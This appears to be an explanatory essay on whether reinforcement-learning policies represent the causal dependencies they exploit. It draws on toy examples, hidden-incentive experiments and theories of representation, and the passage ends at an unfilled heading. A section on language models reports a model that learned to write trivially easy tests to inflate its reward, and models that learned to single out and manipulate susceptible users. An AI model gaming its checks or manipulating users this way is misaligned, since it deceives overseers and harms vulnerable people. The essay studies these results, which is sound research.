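# Testing Whether a Trained Policy Represents a Causal Dependency It Exploits

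## How can a policy exploit a dependency it does not represent?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that maps what the machine observes and remembers to its next action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses the term just as broadly, for a sequence of decision rules that determines each action from the history of observations and earlier decisions. A policy is frozen once training ends and the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) no longer change, though it may still have a memory that fills up as it runs.

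Rewards mostly depend on the effects of actions. A delivery robot earns its reward because turning its wheels moves it down a corridor, and a chatbot earns a thumbs-up because its reply pleased the person reading it. Training in such an environment tends to produce behaviour that fits the environment's causal structure. The trained policy sometimes contains an internal model of that structure, which it uses to work out what its actions will do, but the fit alone doesn't show this. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) cites model-free reinforcement learning, which learns which actions lead to reward without learning how the environment responds, as a prime example of adaptive behaviour in a system with no explicit internal model. The paper adds that many organisms thrive with only a limited ability to build such a model. A well-adapted action may therefore be a habit formed by past reward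 or the result of a calculation about consequences, and the two can look the same from the outside.

The experiments that try to tell them apart use terms from the study of causation. A causal dependency is a link by which changing one thing changes another. A causal graph shows these links as arrows between variables, from each cause to its direct effects. An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, which *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) adopts, do(X = x) replaces whatever mechanism normally determines X with the constant x. Observing that X has a value and setting X to that value can lead to different expectations about everything else. Umbrellas on the street are good evidence of rain, but handing out umbrellas doesn't change the weather. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore put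 "seeing", written P(y | x), and "doing", written P(y | do(x)), on separate levels.

### A switch and a distant door

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel on the far side of a door. A switch near its starting point opens the door, but pressing it subtracts 0.1 from the robot's reward. If the robot doesn't press the switch, the door is still open half the time. The reward is 1 for a delivery and 0 for a failed delivery. Pressing the switch therefore earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and not pressing it earns 0.5 on average.

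The causal graph has arrows from the press to the door, from the door to the delivery and from the delivery to the reward, plus a separate arrow from the press to the reward for the penalty on pressing. The 0.4 advantage of pressing depends entirely on the arrow from the press to the door. If the wire were cut and the door stood open half the time whatever the robot did, pressing would earn 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 for not pressing. Any policy that presses in the intact building exploits the dependency, meaning that it scores better because the dependency holds. This follows from the policy's score and the building's wiring alone, so it doesn't establish whether the policy represents the dependency.

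One possible policy is a reflex that stores a single number p, the probability of pressing, with p close to 1. Nothing in it refers to doors. Another policy stores two estimates, the chance that the door is open after a press (1) and the chance that it is open otherwise (0.5). It subtracts the second from the first and presses if the difference exceeds the penalty for pressing. The difference is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1, so it presses. Both policies press every time and earn 0.9.

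Training can produce the reflex through a standard method called REINFORCE, one of the earliest algorithms that adjust a policy directly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how the algorithm runs the policy in the environment and, after each episode, changes its parameters to make actions that led to high returns more probable and those that led to low returns less probable. The robot's training log might list these actions and rewards: pressed, 0.9; did not press, 1; did not press, 0; pressed, 0.9. If the policy presses with probability p, its expected reward is 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 0.4p. If p comes from an adjustable parameter θ through the usual S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the slope of expected reward with respect to θ is 0.4p(1 − p). This slope is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so on average each update makes pressing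 more likely until the robot nearly always presses.

The figure 0.4 already includes the door's whole effect, and the algorithm never has to break that figure into its components, so it needs no variable for the door. The building determines whether a press opens the door, and the algorithm receives the result as a reward.

The same log would also strengthen the policy that calculates. If the robot pressed because it compared two door probabilities, a high return for pressing gives that comparison more influence over its actions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats reinforcement learning as a selection process, in which whatever computation led to the rewarded action gains influence. Its example is a circuit for picking up rubbish, which runs a stored grabbing routine when a rubbish detector fires near the centre of the visual field. Such a circuit gains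 influence if grabbing is rewarded, and so does a computation that chooses actions for their expected results. The essay also lists factors other than reward that could favour one kind of policy. General-purpose computations may take fewer parameters to cover many situations, while narrow heuristics run faster. So a given network may well tend to learn one kind of policy rather than the other, but the rewards in the switch example do not reveal which, because they are the same for both.

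The reflex does carry some information about the wire. If the wire had been cut during training, p would have ended up near 0, so a value near 1 is a trace of the connection. Whether that trace counts as a representation depends on what one requires of a representation. But the trace shows only that pressing was rewarded, not why, since p could be the same 0.99 if the switch had paid out coins.

### Learners with one or two numbers

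It is hard to rule out that a large network contains a model somewhere in its weights, but an older set of experiments used learners with almost no room for one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that raise their scores by changing the data they will meet later. For example, a news recommender graded on predicting clicks can get better at predicting, or it can make its users more predictable, and its designers would usually count only the first as doing its job. The paper calls an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the score, and revealed to a particular learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. To find out which training methods reveal such incentives, the paper uses two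 environments simple enough that a revealed incentive should show up in the learner's behaviour. It calls them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

The prediction test has no inputs. At each step the learner outputs guesses for two random targets and is scored by squared error. Both targets average zero. Target 2 always has variance 1, while target 1's variance depends on a hidden state set by the learner's previous output. The variance is 0 if the previous guess for target 2 was above 0.5, and σ² otherwise. Guessing zero for both targets minimizes the expected error on the current step. Guessing just above 0.5 for target 2 adds about 0.25 to that error but reduces the next step's by σ², so a learner that minimized long-run error would do this whenever σ² exceeds 0.25. The learner consists only of the two guesses, so it has nowhere to represent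 that target 1's variance depends on the guess for target 2.

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of predictions that alter what they predict, calls the two ways to reach a low error learning and steering. Learning fits the current data, and steering changes the data so that they are easier to fit. In the prediction test, guessing zero is learning and guessing above 0.5 is steering.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, and the reward depends on that choice and on the choice one step earlier:

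| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did before, defecting gives 1/2 more reward on the current step than cooperating. But the current reward is 1 higher if the learner cooperated on the previous step than if it defected. A learner that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. The policy has a single parameter, which sets the probability of defecting, and it receives no observations, not even of its last move. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE and a discount factor of zero, which means that later rewards don't count towards the credit for an action. The intended behaviour is therefore short-sighted, so a learner passes if it defects and fails if it mostly cooperates.

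If c is the probability of cooperating now and c′ is the probability of having cooperated one step before, the expected reward is c′ − c/2 − 1/2. Short-sighted training holds c′ fixed and adjusts c, so the reward falls by 1/2 per unit increase in c, and plain REINFORCE drives the learner to defect. If the policy is instead held constant over time, c′ equals c and the expected reward becomes (c − 1)/2, which rises by 1/2 per unit increase in c. Whether training favors defection or cooperation therefore depends on whether it compares actions within a step or policies that have been running for a while.

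Plain gradient training makes the within-step comparison in both tests. In the prediction test, the gradient of the current error has no term for the next step's variance, and the guess for target 2 settles around zero. Learners trained this way, with nothing added, passed and almost never showed the far-sighted behaviour.

### How selection picks the far-sighted behaviour

Then the researchers added population-based training, which *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced for tuning a group of models and their training settings together. Many learners train side by side. Every T steps, the method ranks them by performance, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly perturbs the training settings, such as the learning rate. Because the copies include the learners' parameters, selection acts directly on how much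 each learner cooperates.

Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners by their reward on the last step of the interval. This ranking favours cooperators, even though it counts only one step and the rewards were the same as before. A learner's last move and the move before it come from nearly the same parameter value, so c′ is close to c, and the ranking on average follows (c − 1)/2. More cooperative learners therefore tend to rank higher, and the method copies them. Within each interval, REINFORCE still pushes every learner towards defection, so it works against selection. Shorter intervals made selection more frequent and produced more cooperation. Larger populations also produced more cooperation (the experiments used 10, 100 and 1,000 learners), because they are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for selection to copy. In the prediction test, the same treatment produced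 learners that kept their guess for target 2 high even though this increased their error.

A thought experiment in the paper's appendix shows that defection has trouble taking over because a defector gains only once and then falls in the ranking. Five learners cooperate and each earns 0. One switches to defection, earns 1/2, and selection copies it onto a neighbour. On the next step, the neighbour earns the one-off 1/2, while the original defector drops to −1/2, the lowest of the five, because it defected on the previous step.

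So the population ends up with policies that exploit the link between one step's action and the next step's reward, but neither the learner nor the ranking step represents that link. The learner has a single parameter, which leaves no place for it, and the ranking step only sorts scores and copies numbers. As in the switch example, the dependency affects the rewards, and through them the final parameter value.

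Krueger and colleagues proposed two mechanisms and ran a control for each. The first is that selection may operate over a longer period than the inner training. To isolate this, they replaced population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximised the summed reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared again, but only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer horizon causes it. Population-based training, however, had produced cooperation even at T = 1, which a longer horizon cannot explain. They suggested that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so cooperation correlates with high reward even on a single step.

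The control for the correlation used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. There was no population and no outer layer. The discount factor was again zero, and the learner chose at random one step in ten. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be the averages of the table's columns, 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so defection would have a clearly higher estimate. But a learner that repeats one action for a while mostly defects after defecting and cooperates after cooperating. The entries for those cases, −1/2 (defect after defect) and 0 (cooperate after cooperate), then count for more in the averages, and the gap between the two estimates can close.

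In three of five runs it did close, and the learner cooperated around 80 to 90% of the time. Of 30 runs, including those five, 10 failed. Both estimates stayed around −0.07 in the failed runs, but separated to about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting in the runs that passed. The failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, although they had no proof that the effect was permanent. To produce the effect, they planted one artificial memory of an unrewarding defection and fixed the starting state to "cooperated". Without a set-up of this kind, the learner always ended up defecting. The result shows that Q-learning can fail this way, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary Q-learning does.

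In causal terms, the Q-learner mistakes seeing for doing.

The learner estimates how much reward goes along with cooperating, P(reward | cooperate), which mixes in the benefit of having cooperated earlier. An intervention that set the current move and left the past alone would show defection ahead by 1/2 in both rows of the table. The learner thus arrives at the profitable long-run behaviour through a wrong estimate of its action's immediate effect, without coming close to representing the dependency.

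The paper also tests a remedy called context swapping. Each of N learners moves to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of its cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the formula, c′ now belongs to another learner. A learner's cooperation therefore only lowers its own score while raising a rival's, and selection works against cooperators. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the far-sighted behaviour to nearly the level of plain training, except with ten learners and T = 1, where cooperation still reached 20% in places. None of the Q-learning runs with context swapping settled into mostly cooperating.

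### A recommender that changes its users

The third environment in the paper is a crude simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender sees a user's type and picks an article. Users who like their article become more loyal and visit more often, and every user becomes slightly more interested in the topic the recommender showed them. The recommender is a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran it 20 times with population-based training, selecting on accuracy, and 20 times without, using matching random seeds.

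Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the mix of users change faster. When the researchers compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy, selection was associated with less drift among the weak ones and with more drift only above 60% accuracy. They took this to mean that only fairly strong performers can pick up the incentive. Context swapping did not help, and they thought it unsuited to this environment because the copies of the user population grow apart, so the best recommendations in one copy may be poor in another.

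Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later ran a version of the same simulation and found that context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it in the end. Constant swapping slowed early learning but also reduced overfitting, so the recommenders became more accurate, and accurate recommenders show people the same topics more often. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt instead scored the recommenders during selection as if users' interests had never changed from their starting point, which is an intervention on the interests within the scoring. This reduced the drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They also ran a recommender that chose at random, and it too caused some drift, because the simulated users become more interested in anything they see. Drift alone is therefore not evidence that a policy exploits the dependency, and it has to be compared with the drift an indifferent policy would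 have caused.

### The same pattern in language models

Counting parameters is enough to show that a learner with one parameter has no model of the dependency it exploits. That argument doesn't work for a large language model, but similar exploits occur there too. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write test cases for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The model earned one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another for writing code that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it came to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as a set in which every answer was the same. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. When training kept the same rewards but credited each step only with its own, the easy tests did not take over, even though the model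 tried such strategies in both conditions. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the model learned the exploit when training let a later reward count towards an earlier action.

The range of possible explanations differs for the trained model, which might represent the fact that easy tests make the next step easier and choose them for that reason, or might only have learned a tendency to choose easy tests. The reward curves fit both explanations. A more unsettling result is similarly ambiguous. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. The models may have been acting strategically, but a learned rule that ties certain cues in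 a user's messages to certain replies would produce the same behaviour.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the selection essay, argues that the difference matters because very similar or identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once a system is in use, depending on what produced the behaviour. In the switch example, the difference would start to matter when somebody rewired the door.

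## What would count as representing the dependency?

Saying that the robot's policy represents the link between the switch and the door can mean three things. The policy may hold information about a variable, such as whether the door is open. It may hold information about how an action changes that variable, such as that pressing the switch opens the door. Or it may use that information to choose whether to press. People often conflate these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

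Suppose the robot now has a camera that shows the door from the switch. The door still stands open half the time, a press still costs 0.1 and a delivery still earns 1. The best behaviour is to press only when the door is closed, which earns 1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, or 0.95 on average. At least three policies would behave this way:

- A closed-door reflex presses whenever the camera shows a closed door. It holds information about the door, but no estimate of what a press will do.
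- A reflex with idle forecasts follows the same rule. Another part of its network correctly forecasts, for each action, whether the door will be open when the robot arrives, but the part that picks the action never reads the forecasts.
- A comparing policy makes the same forecasts and presses if a press would raise the chance of an open door by more than the penalty.

Only the comparing policy acts on information about what a press does. The closed-door reflex acts only on the door's current state. Evidence that a policy uses a variable is therefore not enough to show that it uses the dependency.

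### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) shows how to test neural networks against conditions on representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. Harding's framework divides a network in two at some layer. The first part turns an input into numbers called activations, and the second part turns the activations into the output. The activations represent a property of the inputs if they carry information about it, the network uses that information for its task, and they could in principle misrepresent it. Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

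Information here means mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), which is the uncertainty about a property Z minus the uncertainty that remains once the activations h are known. Harding tests for it with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. If the probe does well on inputs outside its training set, the activations must carry the information. In one of her examples, the language model BERT must fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". A probe that could identify "man" as singular and "children" as plural from the activations would show that BERT has information it needs to rank "waves" above "wave".

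A dependency is harder to test this way than an object, because mutual information requires something that varies. The wire in the robot's building always works, so nothing inside the frozen policy can correlate with its condition. As long as the wire works, a press would open the door exactly when the door is closed. A probe for "a press would open the door" would therefore succeed even on the closed-door reflex, by reading the state of the door. To distinguish a representation of the dependency from a representation of the door's state, an experimenter needs cases in which the wire is dead and the robot has some sign of it.

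A probe can also supply knowledge that the policy lacks. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes this risk for a language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The probe might read the moves from the activations, learn the rules during its own training and work out the board position, even if the model never does. Likewise, a probe on the robot could learn from its training data that doors are open after presses. It could then report an open door when it finds a record that the robot has pressed, so the dependency would be in the probe rather than the policy.

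Harding's criterion of use calls for an intervention in which the experimenter reduces the information about a property in the activations, leaves the rest alone as far as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If removing the information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not show this, even if it counted as a worse answer.

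Editing one property without disturbing others is difficult, because the same activations can carry information about many properties. An edit aimed at a noun's number may also scramble the model's information about sentence structure, and the model then fails for a different reason. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same readings before and after the edit. She also requires the edit to work against every plausible way the rest of the network might read the property, since nobody knows which one it uses. She suggests that researchers can approximate this in practice by training several probes.

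As an example of misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, the experimenter shifts the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should then give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. The comparing policy could make a similar error. If somebody cut the wire, the policy would wrongly forecast that pressing the switch would open the door, and correcting the forecast would stop it from wasting 0.1 on a press that does nothing.

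Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with most of this but drops the misrepresentation criterion. He says an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He takes these four conditions to be jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. He objects to the extra criterion because whether a representation is correct doesn't by itself explain success or failure. A driver who keeps to the highways does as well with a map of Toronto that is right only about the highways as with a perfect one, and a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost.

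The objection is a reason not to treat errors in performance as the sign of misrepresentation. It is less clearly a problem for Harding's criterion, which requires only that a representation could be wrong. Yetman's highway map is wrong about the side streets, so it meets that requirement. Harding also allows that misrepresentation usually, but not always, makes performance worse. Whether or not the possibility of error belongs in the definition of representation, it is a useful test for the robot, because a state that represents the effect of pressing should become false when the wire is cut.

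Yetman's other complaint, which is more important here, is that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city. Likewise, if the robot represents what the switch does, the same internal state should matter when the robot's task is to keep the door shut or let somebody else through.

### Information, usable information and use

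Such disagreements partly reflect different purposes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation into three levels.

In the broadest sense, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This definition is convenient for studying what information a network's layers keep or discard, but it doesn't allow a state to represent something incorrectly. For example, people wearing image-flipping glasses for the first time reach to the wrong side of an object, although their visual system carries as much information about its location as anyone else's.

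A narrower usage counts information as represented only if it is relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could plausibly read, or both. The signal leaving the retina contains the information needed to identify an object, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. Later stages of the visual system reformat the signal so that a simple weighted sum can extract it. Under this usage, a representation can be wrong, but only relative to an assumed task. For example, if a brain area responds to an electrical outlet as it does to a face, the response is an error only if we assume that the area's function is to detect faces.

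The strictest usage counts a state as a representation only if it affects behaviour or other parts of the system. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many parts of its nervous system may carry information about direction. Neuroscientists single out area MT because interfering with it changes the monkey's decisions.

Baker and colleagues do not rank these usages. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound can't yet act on its meaning, but the memory becomes useful as they learn the language. A researcher who looked only for states already in use would miss that memory. Similarly, the robot's idle forecasts have no effect on its present behaviour, but a little more training might connect them to its choices, so someone who wants to predict its behaviour after that training has reason to look for them.

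Even proof that a state affects behaviour doesn't establish what the state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and triggers the frog's strike at prey, but whether it represents food or just small moving things is still disputed. Similarly, a state that makes the robot press could represent something about the door, or only that pressing leads to reward.

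### A definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that experimenters can check. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner in a living room, w. A camera turns the room into an image, α(w), and the first layers of the network, f₁, turn the image into activations. The world model is a simplified version of the situation, here the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains it if there is a simple function g, such as a weighted sum, for which

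g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ maps the real room onto the floor plan. In other words, reading the position from inside the network and measuring it in the room should give the same answer, at least approximately. Both g and φ have to be simple. A complicated g could do the modelling itself, and with no limit on φ one could declare anything at all in the activations to be a model of something.

Two conditions then exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Even counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear picture of social structures and geography, so finding such a picture inside a language model doesn't by itself show that it was learned. A world model is emergent only if no equally simple function could read it from the output. A network that labels reviews as positive or negative must contain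 the review's sentiment somewhere, so its representation of sentiment isn't emergent.

These conditions exclude the closed-door reflex. If one patch of the camera image is bright whenever the door is open, a weighted sum of pixels already gives the state of the door, so the reflex hasn't learned it in this sense. It isn't emergent either, because the robot presses exactly when the door is closed.

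This definition also requires more than correct behaviour. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no point in calling the table a model of the game. They also distinguish having a world model from using it, and call a world model causal if some aspect of the output depends on it. Their example is a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and had a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

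However, the definition covers only the current state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to future work. A network could meet all the definition's conditions for the door and still contain nothing about what a press does. To cover the dependency, the model would also have to include the state that follows each possible action, and the network's choices would have to depend on that part of the model.

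### Does the dependency need a state of its own?

All these accounts assume that the policy has an internal state we can examine. The original reflex had no camera and stored only the probability p of pressing, so there is almost nothing to examine. Yet p is close to 1 because the wire works. On one view, such a policy encodes the dependency tacitly, in the fit between its behaviour and its surroundings. On the opposing view, representation requires a state that could change while the rest of the policy stayed the same.

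Respectable theories support the tacit view. Goldstein and Levinstein survey conditions on representation, including that a state carries information, that it causes behaviour, and that a selection process gave it its role. The number p meets these three fairly well. It carries some information about the wire, it causes the pressing, and training raised it because pressing was rewarded.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and argued that much intelligent behaviour needs no representation of the traditional kind. In 1991 he called representation "the wrong unit of abstraction in building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems" (quoted in Jordanous, 2020, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*). Artificial intelligence at the time relied on explicit facts, such as that a person can sit on a chair. Brooks objected that the researchers who wrote down such facts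 had already done the difficult part, deciding what mattered, and had left the program little to do but search. His own robots had layers of simple connections from sensors to motors and kept checking the world instead of consulting a stored description of it. Maintaining a full description takes a lot of computing, and a robot that can sense its surroundings has little need of one. Brooks also pointed to insects, which fly and navigate with about a hundred thousand neurons.

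If Brooks is right, good behaviour is poor evidence of an internal model, because simpler machinery can produce the same behaviour. On the tacit view, by contrast, the machinery as a whole encodes the dependency. Brooks rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but not every kind of representation. Later in 1991 he complained that critics had misread him on this, and said that his robots could have partial models of the world.

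Those who require a separable state can reply that the tacit view erases the distinction between exploiting a dependency and representing it, because it treats a good fit as enough for representation. The trace in p also shows only whether pressing increased net reward, not why. If the wire worked but each press carried a penalty of 0.6, training would push p towards 0, just as it would with a dead wire.

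Harding's requirement that an intervention leave other information alone makes this precise. Any edit to p that changes what it indicates about the wire also changes what it indicates about the penalty. But if a policy stores separate estimates of the door's chances, we can lower the estimate for a press from 1 to 0.5 and leave the penalty untouched. And if that policy receives the new penalty of 0.6, it stops pressing without any change to its estimates.

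A machine also can't handle every task by checking the world. The philosopher Andy Clark argued in 1999 that inner models would become more common as tasks became more "representation-hungry", meaning more concerned with things that are distant, abstract or non-existent. The result of a press that the robot hasn't made is non-existent in this sense, so no camera can show it. A reflex can still work if past rewards covered the case, but in a new case neither past rewards nor present observations can guide it.

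The tacit side can fairly argue that a search for a single variable representing what the switch does could fail even in a network that holds much of the relevant information. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree. It ranges from systems that only memorise their training data, which have none, to systems with a great deal, whose internal models compactly capture how things depend on each other and predict well in many conditions. Freeborn expects most real networks to fall in between, with their competence spread over fragments that are each reliable locally but don't match the variables a person would choose.

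This is compatible with the separable view, because a separable state doesn't have to sit in one place. A pattern spread across thousands of neurons would qualify if changing it altered the forecast for a press and little else. The test for the robot is whether its information about the effect of pressing can combine with a new penalty or goal. By that standard, the single number p is a habit, even though the wire helped produce it.

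### Which tests bear on which claim

Probes can give evidence about whether a policy holds information about the door and, if the wire varies, about the effect of pressing. They can't distinguish the comparing policy from the reflex that makes forecasts but doesn't use them, because both contain the forecasts. Activation interventions, which change a network's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes, can give evidence about whether a policy uses the information. Changing the forecast for a press from "open" to "closed" would stop the comparing policy from pressing but wouldn't affect the reflex.

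Transfer tests measure performance when dependencies or goals differ from those of training. The results depend both on whether the policy has information about an action's effect and on whether it uses that information. Some theorems show how to extract a model from a policy's choices. If the robot were told that a press now carries a penalty of 1.2, more than a delivery is worth, the comparing policy would stop pressing and both reflexes would continue. But a reflex trained with many different penalties might have learned a cut-off, so passing such a test is weaker evidence when training covered similar cases.

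Environment edits change a frozen policy's surroundings to see whether its behavior changes. They can reveal whether the policy uses a representation of the dependency only if it gets some sign of the edit. If somebody cuts the wire where the policy can't see it, the comparing policy will at first press the dead switch, as the reflexes do, because its forecasts haven't changed.

If the wire stays cut and training continues, pressing loses 0.1 and gains nothing. Enough further training would therefore teach all three policies to stop pressing, whether or not they ever contained a forecast.

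## When behaviour adapts to a changed mechanism, is it the policy or its training that adapts?

If the robot stops pressing some time after somebody cuts the wire, something has adapted to the cut. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of adaptation to define an agent, which is roughly a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm meets the definition if it would change its prices on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not meet it, because the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

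This looks like the right test for the robot, since a habit shouldn't change just because an action has lost its effect. But the result depends on whether "the system" means the trained policy alone or both the policy and the training that produced it.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up in the square it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite square. Cheese lies in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

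A mouse that goes right finds the cheese if it reaches the right square and the cheese is there, which has probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is on the left, which has probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The total is 0.70, compared with 0.30 for going left, so the mouse should go right. If q changes to 0.1, going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30 and going left with probability 0.70, so the best choice flips. In general, the probability of finding the cheese is higher by (2p − 1)(2q − 1) for going right than for going left, so the best choice also flips if the ice gets so slippery that p drops below one half while q stays at 0.9.

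In this method, object-level variables describe a single trial: the mouse's choice D, its position X and its utility U, with arrows from D to X and from X to U. Each has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, that determines how it depends on its causes. Here X̃ stands for p, Ũ stands for q, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. An arrow from Ũ to D̃ means that changing where the cheese usually lies changes the mouse's rule.

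Suppose the mouse plays the game many times and can revise its rule only between trials. Moving the cheese in one trial, after the mouse has settled on a rule, is an object-level intervention, and the mouse cannot adapt to it. Changing q in every trial is a mechanism intervention. The experimenter waits until the mouse's learning has settled, then measures its new rule over many further trials.

### From experiments to a graph of decisions

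Kenton and colleagues find the arrows with a procedure they call leave-one-out causal discovery. For each ordered pair of variables, the experimenter fixes all the other variables, varies the first and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse example has six variables, which make 30 ordered pairs. With p fixed at 0.75, changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the mouse go left instead of right, which gives an arrow from Ũ to D̃. With q fixed at 0.9, changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 has the same effect, which gives an arrow from X̃ to D̃.

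The mouse's rule responds to both mechanisms, but the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake and cares about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. Further experiments bring this out by cutting links. The experimenter makes a variable stop depending on its causes, and does so in every trial so that the mouse can adapt. An arrow from some mechanism W̃ to D̃ is called terminal if it meets two conditions:

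- D̃ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter has cut the effects of W on everything downstream.
- D̃ stops responding to W̃ once the experimenter has cut the effects of D itself.

The arrow from Ũ to D̃ meets both conditions. It meets the first because U has no downstream effects to cut, and the second because a mouse whose choice no longer affects its position has no reason to respond to q. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ fails the first condition, because the mouse stops adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it finds the cheese.

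A second algorithm converts the result into a graph of decisions and utilities. It labels a variable a decision if the variable's mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism sends one. It labels all other variables chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm correctly labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable.

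In the robot's building, the relevant arrow runs from the door's mechanism, which includes the wire, to the rule for pressing. This arrow exists if permanently cutting the wire eventually changes the rule.

### What the system has to be able to notice

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct graph under five assumptions. The most important here is that every agent maximises its expected utility after any mechanism intervention, which requires that the agent can become aware of the change and respond to it. They also assume that agents break ties between equally good rules in a fixed order, that only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows, and that the experimenter can install any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes. The last assumption is that each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains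 at least one of each. A human and a robot assistant that share one utility violate this assumption, and the method wrongly merges them into one agent.

An experimenter can easily make people aware of a change by telling them about it. This is harder with other systems, and a system that doesn't adapt may have had no way to find out. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could become aware through repeated trials. That is reasonable for finding agents, but it makes it harder to test for a representation, because repeated trials let reward change the rule directly.

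An appendix to Kenton and colleagues' paper shows how this happens with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. In a graph of two rounds, the reward mechanism affects the first reward, and the first reward affects the decision rule for the second round. They then remove the first round's choice and reward from the graph and merge the two rounds, which leaves a single arrow from the reward mechanism to the decision rule. So such an arrow may mean only that rewards pushed some parameters up or down, which is also how the reflex robot learned to press.

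### The thermostat and its designers

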